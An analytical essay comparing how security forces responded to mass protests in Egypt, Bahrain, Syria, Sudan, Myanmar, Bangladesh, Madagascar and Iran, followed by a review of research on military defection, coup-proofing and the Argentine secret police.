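Phone cameras have made it easier to tell which units fired on a crowd and which stood aside, but soldiers are no easier to count. The force ratios below use common estimates of each country's armed forces, plus police where a reasonable figure exists, so small differences between the ratios mean little.

| Case | Forces per 1,000 inhabitants | Weapons used on crowds | Orders | Defection | Outcome |
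|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt 2011 | 9 | Police firearms, tear gas | No proven order to the army to fire | Army as an institution | President resigned; generals took power |
| Bahrain 2011 | 16 | Shotguns, tear gas; tanks in support | Clear the protest camp | Almost none | Monarchy survived |
| Syria from 2011 | 14 | Rifles, then tanks and artillery | Shoot | Tens of thousands deserted | Government survived until armed groups won in 2024 |
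| Sudan 2019 | 3 | Rifles | Bashir's are disputed; generals ordered the June dispersal | Junior soldiers, then the generals | President removed; generals took power |
| Myanmar from 2021 | 3–7 | Rifles, grenades, later aircraft | Shoot | Thousands of individuals | Junta survived, with a civil war |
| Bangladesh 2024 | 2 | Rifles, shotguns | Use lethal force | Army leadership, at the end | Prime minister fled; civilians took over |
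| Madagascar 2025 | Under 1 | Tear gas, some live rounds | Disperse protests | One unit, then most others | President fled; a colonel took power |
| Iran 2025–26 | 7, without police or Basij | Shotguns, rifles, heavy machine guns | Reportedly, act without restraint | Scattered reports, low ranks | Islamic Republic survived |

The four governments that withstood unarmed protest generally had more personnel per inhabitant than the four that fell, although Egypt is a clear exception. The pattern makes sense because a larger force has more loyal men left after any given share defects. But rulers who expect a revolt may also build large forces and choose recruits carefully, in which case the choice of recruits could matter more than the size of the force.

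### Egypt, Bahrain and Syria in 2011

Hosni Mubarak had ruled Egypt for almost thirty years when mass protests began on 25 January 2011. The police did nearly all the shooting, and an official inquiry later counted at least 846 dead. On 28 January crowds overwhelmed the riot police in Cairo and other cities, so Mubarak sent in the army. Soldiers parked their tanks around Tahrir Square and let people climb on them. On 31 January the army announced that it would not use force against the protesters. Mubarak resigned on 11 February, and a council of generals took over.

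Accounts differ on whether Mubarak told the army to shoot. His defence minister, Mohamed Tantawi, testified that nobody gave such an order. Many of the generals also had their own reason to let Mubarak go, because they did not want his son Gamal, a former banker, to succeed him.

The Egyptian generals' restraint depended on who was protesting. In August 2013, six weeks after the army removed President Morsi, police with army support broke up a sit-in by his supporters around Cairo's Rabaa mosque. Human Rights Watch counted at least 817 dead in one day. The state had much the same forces and weapons as in 2011, but now the generals were defending a government they had installed, and many Egyptians supported them.

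Bahrain's Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia citizenry and recruits soldiers and police largely from the Sunni minority and from Sunni countries such as Pakistan and Jordan. Protesters camped at the Pearl Roundabout in the capital from 14 February 2011. Police cleared the camp three days later, killing four people, and soldiers fired on marchers the next day. The government then pulled its forces back, and much larger crowds returned. On 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police crossed the causeway from Saudi Arabia. Two days later Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout for the second and final time.

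The reinforcements probably mattered more because they freed Bahraini personnel and sent a message than because of what they did themselves. They mainly guarded important sites, and an independent commission that the king appointed found no evidence that they had committed abuses against protesters. The commission counted 35 deaths in two months, including five among the security forces. This was far fewer than in Egypt, even though the movement in Bahrain failed. Perhaps the security forces in Bahrain didn't need to kill as many people because everybody expected them to obey orders.

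Syria had about 300,000 men in its armed forces in March 2011, when security forces began to shoot at mostly unarmed protesters. Dozens of deserters later told Human Rights Watch that their commanders had ordered them to fire. In July, some deserters announced the formation of the Free Syrian Army, after which the opposition was no longer unarmed. By December, the United Nations put the death toll above 5,000. Tens of thousands of soldiers eventually deserted.

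Bashar al-Assad kept conscript units whose loyalty he doubted in their barracks and sent out the few divisions he trusted. Joseph Holliday of the Institute for the Study of War estimated in 2013 that Assad could rely on only about a third of his army's combat forces. Most deserters left with rifles, while the government kept the tanks, artillery and aircraft, so each deserter offset much less than one loyal soldier. Assad still needed outside help to stay in power, from Iranian-backed militias and, from 2015, the Russian air force.

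The Assad regime fell in eleven days. Armed groups led by the Islamist organisation Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began advancing on Aleppo on 27 November 2024 and entered Damascus on 8 December. The army had far more heavy weapons, but its soldiers were badly paid and mostly abandoned their positions. Assad ordered a 50 percent pay rise four days before he fled. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him. A loyal core of troops with heavy weapons had protected the regime for thirteen years, but the weapons were of little use once those troops stopped fighting.

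### Sudan, 2019

Protests against Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's president since 1989, began over bread prices in December 2018. On 6 April 2019 a huge crowd reached the army's headquarters in Khartoum and stayed there. When security agents and militiamen tried to drive the protesters away over the next few nights, some soldiers and junior officers fired back to protect them. The generals arrested Bashir on 11 April.

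Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the commander of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, claimed afterwards that Bashir had cited a religious ruling that allowed him to kill a third of the population, and that the commanders had refused. Kuran's argument about testimony after a ruler's fall applies especially to Dagalo, because on 3 June his men led an attack on the same sit-in. They shot people and threw bodies into the Nile. A doctors' committee counted more than 120 dead, and an official investigation counted 87. A spokesman for the ruling generals acknowledged that they had ordered the dispersal but said it had gone wrong.

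Many Rapid Support Forces fighters came from Darfur, hundreds of miles away, and had fought a brutal war there. They had no neighbours in the crowd and little reason to worry about which side Khartoum's garrison would take. The generals could remove Bashir without the army having to shoot, then use these fighters to clear the square instead of the soldiers who had defended it.

The killing backfired to some extent. On 30 June very large crowds marched across the country, and in August the generals agreed to share power with civilians. The generals took back full power in a coup in October 2021, and in April 2023 the army and the Rapid Support Forces went to war.

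### Myanmar from 2021

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, and within weeks millions of people had joined protests and strikes. Soldiers and police began to use live ammunition widely at the end of February. On 27 March, a holiday honouring the army, they killed more than 100 people. By mid-April the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, a local monitoring group, had counted more than 700 dead.

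The opposition later claimed that more than 10,000 soldiers and police had defected, but they left one by one or in small groups. Most soldiers live with their families in military compounds, where officers can watch them and punish relatives. No large combat unit changed sides during the protests, and the generals cleared the streets.

In Myanmar, obedient soldiers with rifles defeated the marchers but did not end the resistance. Opponents of the junta formed armed groups and allied themselves with ethnic armies that had been fighting the state for decades. The army has not defeated these groups, although its soldiers still obey orders and it has an air force. One of its air strikes, on a gathering at Pazigyi village in April 2023, killed about 160 people. Between October 2023 and August 2024 the army lost dozens of towns and a regional headquarters, though it has since recovered some ground.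 It began enforcing conscription in 2024 because it was short of men.

### Bangladesh, 2024

In July 2024 Bangladeshi students protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for the descendants of veterans. Sheikh Hasina, prime minister since 2009, responded with police, armed members of her party, an internet shutdown and finally a curfew. The United Nations human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces. The BBC authenticated a recording in which Hasina says she has authorised lethal weapons. The killings led the protesters to demand her resignation.

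In Bangladesh in 2024, soldiers enforced the July curfew and sometimes fired. But on the night of 4 August, the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met his commanders and they decided not to shoot at civilians to enforce a new curfew. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina had appointed him, a relative by marriage, only weeks before, so choosing the army chief does not guarantee a ruler the army's obedience. She fled to India on 5 August as crowds approached her residence.

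Bangladesh's army earns money and prestige from UN peacekeeping. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, later said his office had warned the army that it might lose this role if it joined the crackdown. The army said it had received no such message. Officers could have worked out the risk even without a warning.

### Madagascar, 2025

The protests that drove Andry Rajoelina out of Madagascar began on 25 September 2025 over water and power cuts. The UN reported at least 22 deaths in the first days, and the government disputed the number. Madagascar has roughly 22,000 soldiers and gendarmes for more than 30 million people, too few to hold several cities at once.

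CAPSAT, the unit that mutinied on 11 October, handles the army's personnel and administration and is not an especially powerful combat force. But it had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, and other officers would have remembered that the side it joined had won. A faction of the gendarmerie, which had done much of the repression, took over the gendarmerie's command and joined the mutineers. This looks more like Singh's coordination game among officers than a slow collapse of morale.

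### Where the army took power

Mubarak, Bashir, Hasina and Rajoelina lost office during mass campaigns for their removal, and NAVCO's rules would probably count these campaigns as successes. But officers took power in Egypt, Sudan and Madagascar. Bangladesh was the only one of the four countries where the army quickly handed power to civilians, led by the economist Muhammad Yunus, and an elected government followed in 2026.

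The ruler's fall is the right outcome to study if the question is whether superior weapons can keep a ruler in office. But it is a poor measure of what the protesters gained and weak evidence of whether soldiers object to killing civilians. Egypt's security forces carried out a massacre two and a half years after the army refused to defend Mubarak, and in Sudan the killings of 3 June came less than eight weeks after the coup. In both countries, the generals may have been unwilling to use lethal force for that particular president but quite willing to order it in their own interest.

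### Iran: from price protests to mass killing

Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025 in central Tehran after the currency collapsed. *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that President Masoud Pezeshkian promised to listen, replaced the head of the central bank and offered the poorest Iranians a small monthly payment. Within days the crowds were demanding an end to the Islamic Republic. In the third week, Long War Journal's *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran's nationwide movement defies containment* (2026) listed at least 574 protest sites in 185 cities. The journal's publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is hostile to the Iranian government, but UN investigators later found protests in more than 200 cities across all 31 provinces.

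Security forces in Iran began shooting early in the uprising. Human Rights Watch (2026) and Amnesty International published pictures of 28 people whom security forces had killed between 31 December and 3 January. On 3 January the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, distinguished protest from riot and urged the authorities to put rioters "in their place". The crowds still grew. Millions of people were in the streets on the evening of 8 January, according to the UN's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026).

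The government cut communications that evening, and the killing increased sharply soon afterwards. Eyewitnesses told the Center for Human Rights in Iran (2026) that shoot-to-kill orders went out between 8 and 9 p.m. Protesters in Tehran told the German broadcaster DW of a similar change in the security forces, which had at first concentrated on dispersing them (Kiani 2026). The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered a decisive crackdown "without any restraint". The leadership wanted the protests crushed, and enough men carried out its orders. In Leipzig and Tahrir Square, by contrast, nobody can show that the army or police received an order to fire.

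The *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* records much smaller crowds between 11 and 13 January and a single protest in the next two weeks. Armed patrols and night-time curfews kept people at home.

### Weapons that most armies already own

Iranian forces used shotguns loaded with metal pellets, handguns, Kalashnikov-pattern rifles and DShK heavy machine guns, a Soviet design from the 1930s. They fired into crowds from the roofs of homes, mosques and police stations, according to Amnesty International's *Iran*, which relied on verified videos and eyewitnesses. In Karaj, west of Tehran, they used tear gas to trap demonstrators in narrow alleys before opening fire, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). Witnesses also described lasers that marked people for snipers.

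The commander of the police special forces said that his men had used only equipment such as water cannon, paintball guns and flashbangs. His claim is hard to reconcile with the injuries. More than 700 people sought treatment for eye wounds at one Tehran hospital between 8 and 10 January, according to *UN* (2026), the Center for Human Rights in Iran's summary of the UN mission's September report.

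Some protesters were violent too, burning vehicles, storming a mosque and throwing petrol bombs. A human rights group's count includes 214 dead members of the security forces, which suggests that some people in the crowds had deadlier weapons than stones. RUSI mentions accounts of "armed agitators", but nobody has established who they were or whether they existed. The human rights group counted about thirty dead protesters for every dead member of the security forces, so organised armed units on the protesters' side, if there were any, could only have played a small part. Kurdish and Baluch guerrillas carried out attacks near the borders, but they fall outside the definition of an unarmed population.

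### The shutdown of 8 January

Iran's government could cut its people off because it had spent years preparing to. Since the early 2010s it has built the National Information Network, a domestic system that can keep approved services running without the global internet. Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, also describes jammers on high structures in cities that can disrupt satellite links (*Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran in 2025*, 2026). On 8 January the authorities went further than usual and disrupted much domestic communication as well.

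Sato reports that the near-total shutdown lasted about three weeks, after which the government restored partial, controlled access. The government cut access again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel began bombing the country. The UN mission's September report gives a single duration, which the Center for Human Rights in Iran reports as nearly five months and The National as more than five. Both figures must include the weeks of partial access.

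A shutdown makes it harder for protesters to organise and for the rest of the country to learn how many people have died. It could also stop a cascade of refusals of the kind Granovetter modelled, since a policeman in Isfahan could not easily hear about a mutiny in Kermanshah while the phones were off. Nobody has shown that this affected the outcome in Iran.

Internet shutdowns have often failed to stop protests. Egypt's government cut the internet on the day the crowds beat its police. Hasina's government did so in July 2024, and she fell in August. The Sudanese marches of 30 June 2019 took place in the middle of a five-week blackout. In Iran, the shutdown and the heaviest shooting began on the same evening, so their effects cannot be separated, but the other cases suggest that the shutdown alone would not have stopped the protests.

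### Who fired and who refused

The UN mission identified special police units, the Revolutionary Guard, uniformed Basij and plainclothes agents at protest sites on 8 January. *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran*, by the Polish state research institute OSW, adds that the authorities used regular Guard troops against crowds, had the army protect government buildings and reportedly brought in up to 5,000 Shia militiamen from Iraq. RUSI found little evidence that the authorities had needed the Guard's elite units.

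The regular army, which relies heavily on conscripts, apparently did not have to shoot at crowds on a large scale. Its leaders declared that they stood with the government and would protect strategic assets, which they had not done in earlier waves of protest. This division of labour results from coup-proofing, and it left the loyalty of the men most likely to sympathise with the protesters largely untested.

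No high-level defections are known to have occurred in January. H. A. Hellyer, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Iran's troubled regime cracks down hard as Trump ratchets up pressure* (2026), said on 10 January that there had been no serious defections among the elite or the security forces. RUSI's longer commentary reached much the same conclusion, and OSW judged that the leadership had kept its cohesion and the loyalty of its forces by presenting the protests as a foreign attack.

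There are some signs of trouble in the lower ranks, but the evidence is thin. A Guard member told The Jerusalem Post, through an intermediary, that he had not reported for duty since 8 January, citing depression and medical treatment, which in Chenoweth's terms is shirking. A Kurdish human rights organisation claimed that the authorities had arrested "dozens" of officers in the city of Kermanshah for refusing to fire. The claim is relayed in *Iran Regime Defections Mount Amid Crackdown, Trump Threat*, published by The Algemeiner, a partisan outlet. But the article also quotes the Guard's own intelligence organisation as saying that it was dealing with "possible acts of abandonment", which it had little reason to invent. Even if the Kermanshah claim is true, a few dozen arrests in one city would be a smaller refusal, relative to the forces available, than the missing militiamen in Leipzig.

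Reports of desertion multiplied in March, during the war. *Pay delays hit Iran security units as morale declines* (2026), from the opposition broadcaster Iran International, cites unnamed people who said that special police units had been paid late for the third time that year and that some men had refused to attend pro-government rallies. The Zambian Observer's *Iran's Security Forces Cracking* reports significant defections in Isfahan and Tabriz, but it repeats a report by Israel's Channel 14, which cited an analyst's unnamed source while Israel was at war with Iran. Neither article identifies a unit that changed sides.

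The government's version is no more reliable. In September the heads of the army and the Guard vowed on Press TV, a state channel, to maintain "unbreakable unity". We can say with some confidence that both organisations still had functioning commands, and that the state was still arresting and executing protesters months after the supposed wave of desertions. Some men probably did leave in March, but late wages and American bombs would explain that at least as well as any objection to shooting civilians.

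### How many people died

Iran's government announced on 21 January that 3,117 people had died. It described 690 as terrorists and the other 2,427 as civilians and security personnel killed by terrorists. A day later, Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) disputed the total, having already documented 3,428 killings. In February, the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) confirmed more than twice the official number. Doctors, morgues and unnamed officials have given much higher estimates. The best known is up to 30,000, from two health ministry officials whom Time magazine quoted in late January.

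| Date (2026) | Source | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Sato, in an interview | More than 5,000 | Estimate of killings by security forces |
| Mid-January | *IRN Country Bulletin* | 12,000–20,000 | Range of estimates |
| 18 January | HRANA | 3,919 | Confirmed; 8,949 more under review |
| 21 January | Iranian government | 3,117 | Official total, all sides |
| 22 January | Iran Human Rights | At least 3,428 | Documented killings |
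| January | OSW | About 13,500 | Estimate, including 500 security personnel |
| Late January | Health officials quoted by Time | Up to 30,000 | Unverified estimate |
| 15 February | HRANA | 7,015 | Confirmed; 11,744 more under review |
| November | HRANA | 7,007 | Confirmed minimum |
| November | Iran Human Rights | 4,200 | Documented minimum |

Later investigations have not settled the death toll. In September the UN mission, which Iran has never let into the country, said it could not establish a definitive figure but had "strong grounds to believe" that the toll was significantly higher than the government's count. It also concluded that many of the violations, including murder and torture, amounted to crimes against humanity. Viviana Krsticevic, a member of the mission, repeated in October that the true toll was likely much higher than the roughly 3,000 names the government had published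 (Ali, 2026, *Iranian regime killed 221 children during January 2026 protests*). Amnesty's Iran researcher, Raha Bahreini, said in a November interview that her organisation could not yet give a number either, but that there was "no doubt that thousands were massacred in less than 48 hours" (The Straits Times, *US-Israeli war created 'horrific' situation for Iranians*).

In February HRANA had 11,744 deaths under review, but the confirmed total that The Straits Times gave nine months later was slightly lower than before. War, fear and confiscated hospital records may have stopped the checking, or many of the cases may have been duplicates or errors. Until someone resolves them, about 7,000 is the best-supported minimum, and anything above 20,000 is possible but has little public evidence behind it. The difference matters less for judging whether soldiers obeyed, because even the official figure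 is several times the UN's count of at least 551 deaths in the 2022 protests.

### Loyal men with ordinary guns

In Bahrain, a tiny kingdom with help from a rich neighbour, obedient forces defeated a very large movement. Iran's government did the same in a country of about 90 million people, defeating protests in more than 200 cities mostly with types of weapons that were available in 1950.

By a rough estimate, the killings might have needed only 20,000 men willing to fire, about a tenth of the Revolutionary Guard's estimated strength of 190,000. This assumes a hundred such men in each of 200 cities. The 7,000 deaths averaged 35 per city, though Tehran and a few others had far more. The real deployment was certainly larger, because men were also needed to guard buildings, make arrests and patrol the streets for weeks, but most of them did not have to shoot anyone.

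The shah lost power in 1979 despite having better weapons, including fighter jets, and more soldiers per inhabitant than the Islamic Republic. He hesitated to order a massacre and depended on conscripts, while his successors gave the order and had a separate force to carry it out.

Iran's case is evidence against the idea that a state needs advanced weapons to survive a mass uprising. Weapons may still matter, since even a rifle gives its owner an enormous advantage over someone with a stone. As with Bahrain, the case does not show whether weapons or obedience matter more, because the government had both.

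### Whether the killing backfired

During Iran's two weeks of protest, repression seems to have had opposite effects depending on its scale. The killings around New Year did not deter people, and the crowds of 8 January were the largest of the protests. The early deaths may have angered people into joining, though the movement was growing quickly anyway. The massacre that began on the night of 8 January emptied the streets within days.

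The other cases fit this loosely. In Egypt and Bangladesh, security forces killed roughly ten people per million inhabitants over weeks, and the protests continued. In Iran, the confirmed deaths alone are close to eighty per million, most of them within two days. The killing in Egypt and Bangladesh stopped partly because the armies refused to put down the protests, so the comparison doesn't show that Mubarak and Hasina fell simply because they killed too few people. And Bahrain's government prevailed with a much lower toll than Iran's.

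Habibpour and Grewal (2026), in *Iran's Massacres Will Haunt the Regime*, argue that the damage to the regime will appear later. They point to Spain, Ukraine, Algeria and China, where families of people killed by the state stayed hostile to it for generations and were more willing to protest when they had the chance. They also think that the massacre has destroyed the credibility of reform from within and strengthened Reza Pahlavi, the last shah's exiled son. Their argument is compatible with everything that has happened since, because they accept that the regime survived in the short term, but it is hard to test because they give no date by which the hostility should have consequences.

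The war has made a test even harder. American and Israeli air strikes killed Khamenei, and his death might have been the kind of opportunity the two authors had in mind, but people under bombardment and a second communications shutdown had other reasons to stay indoors. A dataset that records only whether the leader was gone within a year would wrongly count Iran as a case where repression failed. NAVCO counts a campaign as successful only if it helped bring about the result, and by that standard the uprising failed.

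Massacres do not reliably backfire within about a year, the longest period the datasets can measure. Over longer periods, though, killing protesters in Iran has not prevented larger uprisings. OSW estimates that security forces killed about 1,000 people in the protests of 2019–20 and about 550 in 2022, and each time a larger uprising followed within a few years.

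## Studies of which soldiers defect and why

In January 2026 Iran's government found enough men to shoot at crowds across the country, which Bangladesh's government could no longer do in August 2024. Some researchers try to explain such differences by comparing how whole armies acted in real crises, but they have few cases to compare. Others study individual soldiers and officers. They have covered thousands of people but have hardly ever observed one who had just received an order to fire.

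### Forty armies compared

Croissant and colleagues drew their forty endgames from 79 mostly nonviolent campaigns against autocrats, dropping those that met little repression. They then checked whether features of the regime, the army and the movement were associated with the army's first response. The table shows how many armies responded with large-scale violence. The last column comes from subtracting their figures from the totals.

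| Feature | Repression where present | Repression where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Military government | 9 of 12 | 10 of 28 |
| Army recruited from a favoured group | 11 of 17 | 8 of 23 |
| Army with a record of serious abuses | 14 of 25 | 5 of 15 |
| Rival security organisation | 12 of 28 | 7 of 12 |
| Socially diverse protest movement | 15 of 34 | 4 of 6 |

Armies were most likely to shoot when they ran the government they were defending. The rate was 5 in 14 in party dictatorships and 3 in 12 under personal rulers.

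Past abuses affect whether officers defect because those who have tortured or killed people may face trial under the next government. Five of the six coups also came from armies with bad records, perhaps because seizing power is another way to avoid prosecution. Only 6 of the 25 armies with bad records went over to the opposition without a coup, compared with 9 of the 15 other armies. There are exceptions. Argentina's officers had murdered thousands of their own citizens, yet after losing the Falklands War in 1982 they didn't crush the protests against them, and their rule ended the following year. The Polish army in 1956 and the Chinese army in 1989 had no history of large-scale abuses but still fired on protesters.

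Favoured groups can be regional rather than ethnic. South Korea is one of the world's most ethnically homogeneous countries, but the dictators Park Chung-hee and Chun Doo-hwan promoted a clique of officers from their home region, Kyongsang. In May 1980 Chun sent troops from Kyongsang against protesters in Kwangju, in the rival Cholla region, and hundreds of people died. In 1987 the clique still held the top ranks, but protests spread to every region and drew in the middle class, and the army held back. American pressure and the Olympics due in Seoul the following year also discouraged a crackdown.

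The other cases don't show that a broad movement stops an army from using force. Burma's 1988 uprising was just as broad, and the army crushed it. Most movements in the forty endgames were diverse, so diversity can't explain much of the variation among them.

Forty cases are too few to support fine distinctions. If two of the seven armies that repressed without a rival organisation to watch them had held back, the difference in that row would disappear. The features also overlap, so the table can't separate their effects. For example, a ruler who recruits from his own sect may also use the army for torture.

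In a companion article, *The "dictator's endgame"*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer looked more closely at Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989. They concluded that armies defend a dictator when their leaders' safety and income depend on his survival. According to a summary from GIGA, a German research institute, his promises and threats must also be credible. A general has little reason to kill for a bonus he doesn't expect to receive, or to fear punishment from a ruler he expects to fall.

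### Benefits, ties and the likely winner

Sharon Nepstad compared Egypt, Bahrain and Syria in *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013). She argued that troops stay loyal if the regime gives them economic or political benefits, and that they are more likely to defect if they think it is fragile. An ally's inaction can be a sign of fragility, as when Mikhail Gorbachev declined to rescue the East German leadership in 1989.

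Eva Bellin, in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012), put more weight on the ties between officers and the ruling family. Generals who are related to a ruler or belong to his sect may not survive his fall, whereas an army with its own institutional identity will probably outlast him. She also thought that repressing a very large crowd would harm any army, because a massacre damages its discipline and reputation. Zoltan Barany's *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016) ranks the army's internal cohesion above the other influences.

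All three explain known outcomes, and some of the factors they cite could explain either loyalty or defection. Egypt's generals were rich and influential under Mubarak, which should have made them loyal, but their wealth didn't depend on him personally, so they could also abandon him and stay rich. Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, addresses this by classifying rulers by how they manage the army. Armies recruited from the ruler's own group usually defend him, and armies he neglects in favour of rival forces usually don't. Armies he buys with money and political influence can go either way, as Egypt's did in 2011 and 2013.

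Buying an army's loyalty has ambiguous effects partly because most of the money goes to senior officers. A colonel with an import business has something to lose if the ruler falls, but the conscripts under him have very little. A colonel who doubts that his conscripts will shoot may abandon the ruler rather than give the order.

### How coup-proofing can go wrong

A ruler who fears his generals can divide his forces, giving a second force its own commanders who report directly to him. Anyone planning a coup then has to win over both forces or defeat one of them. The ruler may also rotate officers before they build a following, discourage joint exercises, and promote officers he trusts over more capable ones.

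These measures make a coup harder, but during an uprising they leave some soldiers with less reason and less ability to save the ruler. Soldiers in the less favoured force resent their worse pay and equipment. Newly arrived commanders don't know their men well enough to notice disloyalty, and several separate forces are harder to supervise than one. Units that never train together also cope badly when they have to control a city jointly.

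Tunisia illustrates the difference. Habib Bourguiba, its first president, funded the army well and let its three brigades exercise together, while the interior ministry kept separate forces for unrest. The army resented having to help put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but there are no accounts of insubordination. His successor, Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and poor. In January 2011 the security forces sent against large crowds lacked the training and equipment to handle them. Some defected and others stood idle, and Ben Ali fled the country.

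Researchers who have compared many countries disagree about how much dividing the security forces affects defection, and even about whether it makes defection more or less likely. Marianne Dahl found that it makes large defections more likely. Philipp Lutscher found a U-shaped relationship, in which defection is more likely with very little or very much division and least likely at moderate levels, where rival units restrain one another without too much confusion.

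Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Croissant and colleagues counted a regime as having a rival organisation if it kept at least one civilian security agency to balance and spy on the military. A secret police force with pistols therefore counts the same as a parallel army with tanks, although only the parallel army could fight off a coup.

### Division by task

Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, proposed that a state's purpose in dividing its armed forces affects whether soldiers defect. India has many separate forces, though its governments have had little fear of coups. It keeps heavy units for a war with Pakistan and lighter ones for insurgencies. Dworschak calls this differentiation, and expected it to reduce defection because specialised soldiers are better at their task. Soldiers dislike fighting on the losing side, so those who can handle an uprising have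 less reason to join it.

His data cover 928 campaign-years, with one row for each year of 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. The outcome is whether any part of the security forces openly went over to the opposition that year. Units that merely refused orders or stayed at home don't count. He measured division with an index:

2√*j* + Σ*s*²

Here *j* is the number of separate ground forces and *s* is each force's share of all personnel. A country with a single force scores 3. Two forces of equal size score 3.33, and a 90–10 split scores 3.65. The index is higher for unequal forces because a small unit in a country with a big army is more likely to do specialist work than to counterbalance the army. A score of 5 requires about five forces, with one much larger than the rest.

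Dworschak couldn't tell from the index alone why a government had divided its forces, so he let the index's effect vary with the country's risk of a coup. He estimated that risk from the strength of civil society, the regime's legitimacy and recent coups. His Bayesian logistic regression gives each country its own baseline rate of defection and adjusts for wealth, regime type, military spending, outside support and whether the campaign was violent.

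Where coup risk was very low, raising the index from 3 to 5 cut the predicted chance of defection in a given year from 76 to 14 percent. Where coup risk was very high, more division probably increased defection, but this result is less certain, with an estimated 83 percent probability that the effect was positive.

The 76 percent figure, predicted for a stable country with one undivided army, is hard to believe. Defections occurred in only 22 percent of the campaign-years with a recorded outcome, and the prediction is for an extreme case with few similar countries in the data. Applying the model's average coefficients to a country with median coup risk gives a more plausible fall, from about 41 to 16 percent.

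There are other reasons for caution. The outcome was missing for 336 of the 928 campaign-years. The main model uses estimates for those values, although Dworschak reports that the result holds without them. The highest index scores all come from India, and leaving it out makes the effect somewhat weaker and less certain. Governments that can afford specialised forces may also pay and treat their soldiers better in ways that military spending doesn't measure.

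The arithmetic of loyal shares treated the capacity of each soldier, *k*, and the share who defect, *d*, as independent. If Dworschak's explanation is right, a rise in *k* also lowers *d*, because soldiers with the right training and tools expect to win. By that reasoning, the shah's conscripts in 1978, who had rifles but no riot gear, had less reason to expect success. But Dworschak's data measure how governments organise their forces, not how well they equip them, so they don't test this directly.

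### Asking soldiers during an uprising

In Algeria, researchers had a rare chance to question soldiers during mass protests. In February 2019, millions of people began to protest every Friday against a fifth term for President Abdelaziz Bouteflika. The army chief called for his removal on 26 March, and Bouteflika resigned on 2 April. The protests, known as the Hirak, continued against the rest of the regime for almost another year. Only one protester died, although the same army had killed hundreds of people in 1988.

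Grewal recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements between April 2019 and February 2020. Of the 18,744 Algerians who completed the survey, 3,993 said they had military experience. He removed those who gave no rank, didn't know that a sergeant outranks a corporal, or contradicted themselves, for example by claiming to be both conscripts and officers. That left 2,235 people, about a third of them on active duty. They included 680 ordinary soldiers and only 70 senior officers.

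In the survey, respondents imagined that military personnel had received orders to repress the protesters and said whether they thought the military would agree or refuse. Of these respondents, 73.5 percent thought it would refuse, 10.5 percent thought it would agree, and the rest were neutral.

Before answering, some respondents read a short, randomly chosen factual reminder. Reading about the protesters' chant that "the army and the people are brothers" made conscripts about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint and volunteers about 8 points less likely. A reminder that the opposition wanted democratic control of the armed forces made officers expect more repression but had no such effect on ordinary soldiers. Reading that Russia, Algeria's main arms supplier, backed the government reduced expectations of restraint by about 7 points, while a reminder of the United Nations'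 sympathy for the protesters had no effect.

Participants were randomly assigned what to read, so these differences are better evidence of cause than most findings in this field. But both the differences and the groups are small. If conscripts were spread evenly through the sample, only about 110 of them read about the chant.

Other results are correlations. Respondents who thought the protests were entirely nonviolent were about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint, and among senior officers the difference was about 35 points. But 85 percent of all respondents thought the protests were entirely nonviolent. If the same was true of senior officers, only about ten of them thought otherwise, and the 35-point difference depends on those few answers. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) describes the wider evidence that nonviolent campaigns cause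 defection as limited and mixed.

*Algeria's Uprising* (Grewal, Kilavuz and Kubinec, 2019), an early report based on the first 1,700 military respondents, also found differences by rank. According to the summary in civilresistance.info's *Sharon Grewal*, soldiers and junior officers strongly supported the protests, while senior officers were much more critical of democracy and popular revolution. Such a split could make a general afraid to order troops to use force against protesters.

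The sample has two weaknesses. Anyone could claim to be a soldier, and 37 percent of self-described civilians also got the question about ranks right. The poorest conscripts, who may be the most discontented, couldn't take part because they had no internet access.

The wording is a bigger problem, because no respondent said what he himself would do. Grewal had reasonable grounds for asking about "the military" instead. Admitting that one would disobey, or shoot, could be dangerous, and he argues that soldiers base their decisions on what they expect other soldiers to do. But the army chief had already turned against Bouteflika when the survey began, so respondents may simply have been describing a policy they could see. The army then received no order to fire during the Hirak, so nobody can compare the answers with what soldiers did.

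### Careers in the secret police

Personnel records don't depend on what people are willing to admit. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel traced all 4,287 Argentine army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Between 1975 and 1983, 152 of them served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit that directed the kidnapping, torture and killing of thousands of people.

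The Argentine army promoted officers largely on merit and forced out those it repeatedly passed over. An officer near the bottom of his academy class could therefore expect his career to end early. Work in the battalion was unpleasant and carried a social stigma, so better-placed officers had little reason to want it, but officers with poor prospects could use it to prove their commitment.

The records fit this account. An average infantry officer had an estimated 2.5 percent chance of serving in the battalion if he had finished at the top of his class and a 9 percent chance if he had finished at the bottom. The article calls this a 360 percent increase, but the higher figure is 3.6 times the lower, an increase of 260 percent. Members of the battalion stayed in the army about 16 months longer than comparable officers and retired at higher ranks. The army also tended to assign the weakest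 graduates to the department that carried out the kidnappings.

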